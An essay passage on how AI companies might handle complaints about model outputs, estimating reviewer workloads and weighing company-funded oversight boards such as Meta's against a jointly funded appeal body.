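Companies can handle far more requests when the requests don't need a panel. OpenAI received about 1.63 million requests from people for their own data in 2024 and completed nearly all of them in whole or in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). Such requests require little judgment, so Google's delisting team, whose staff check tens of thousands of pages a month, is a better comparison for disputes over what AI models say.

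Suppose an AI company receives a million complaints a year, and software can merge duplicates and settle all but 5%. Reviewing the remaining 50,000 would take about 15 full-time reviewers at half an hour per complaint, or about 90 at three hours. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people could afford either. An outside panel could then hear a few dozen cases that raise new questions.

Critics are also right that a review body can make a company look accountable without changing much. Meta decides how much new money the Oversight Board gets, and the Board can't overrule its business decisions. Yoshino and Lemos recommend irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published reasons for any similar body at an AI company. Meta's Board already has these, but they haven't protected its budget. Nossel replies that calling the Board toothless only strengthens the case for real recourse. That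 is a good argument for giving people a way to appeal, but it doesn't show that each company should have its own board.

A body that several companies fund would depend less on any one of them. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* describes a partial model, Appeals Centre Europe, which hears European users' appeals about Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Its decisions don't bind the companies, so an AI version would need a contract that made its decisions binding. It would also need access to the request log, because otherwise its members could review an answer without learning that an official had asked for it.
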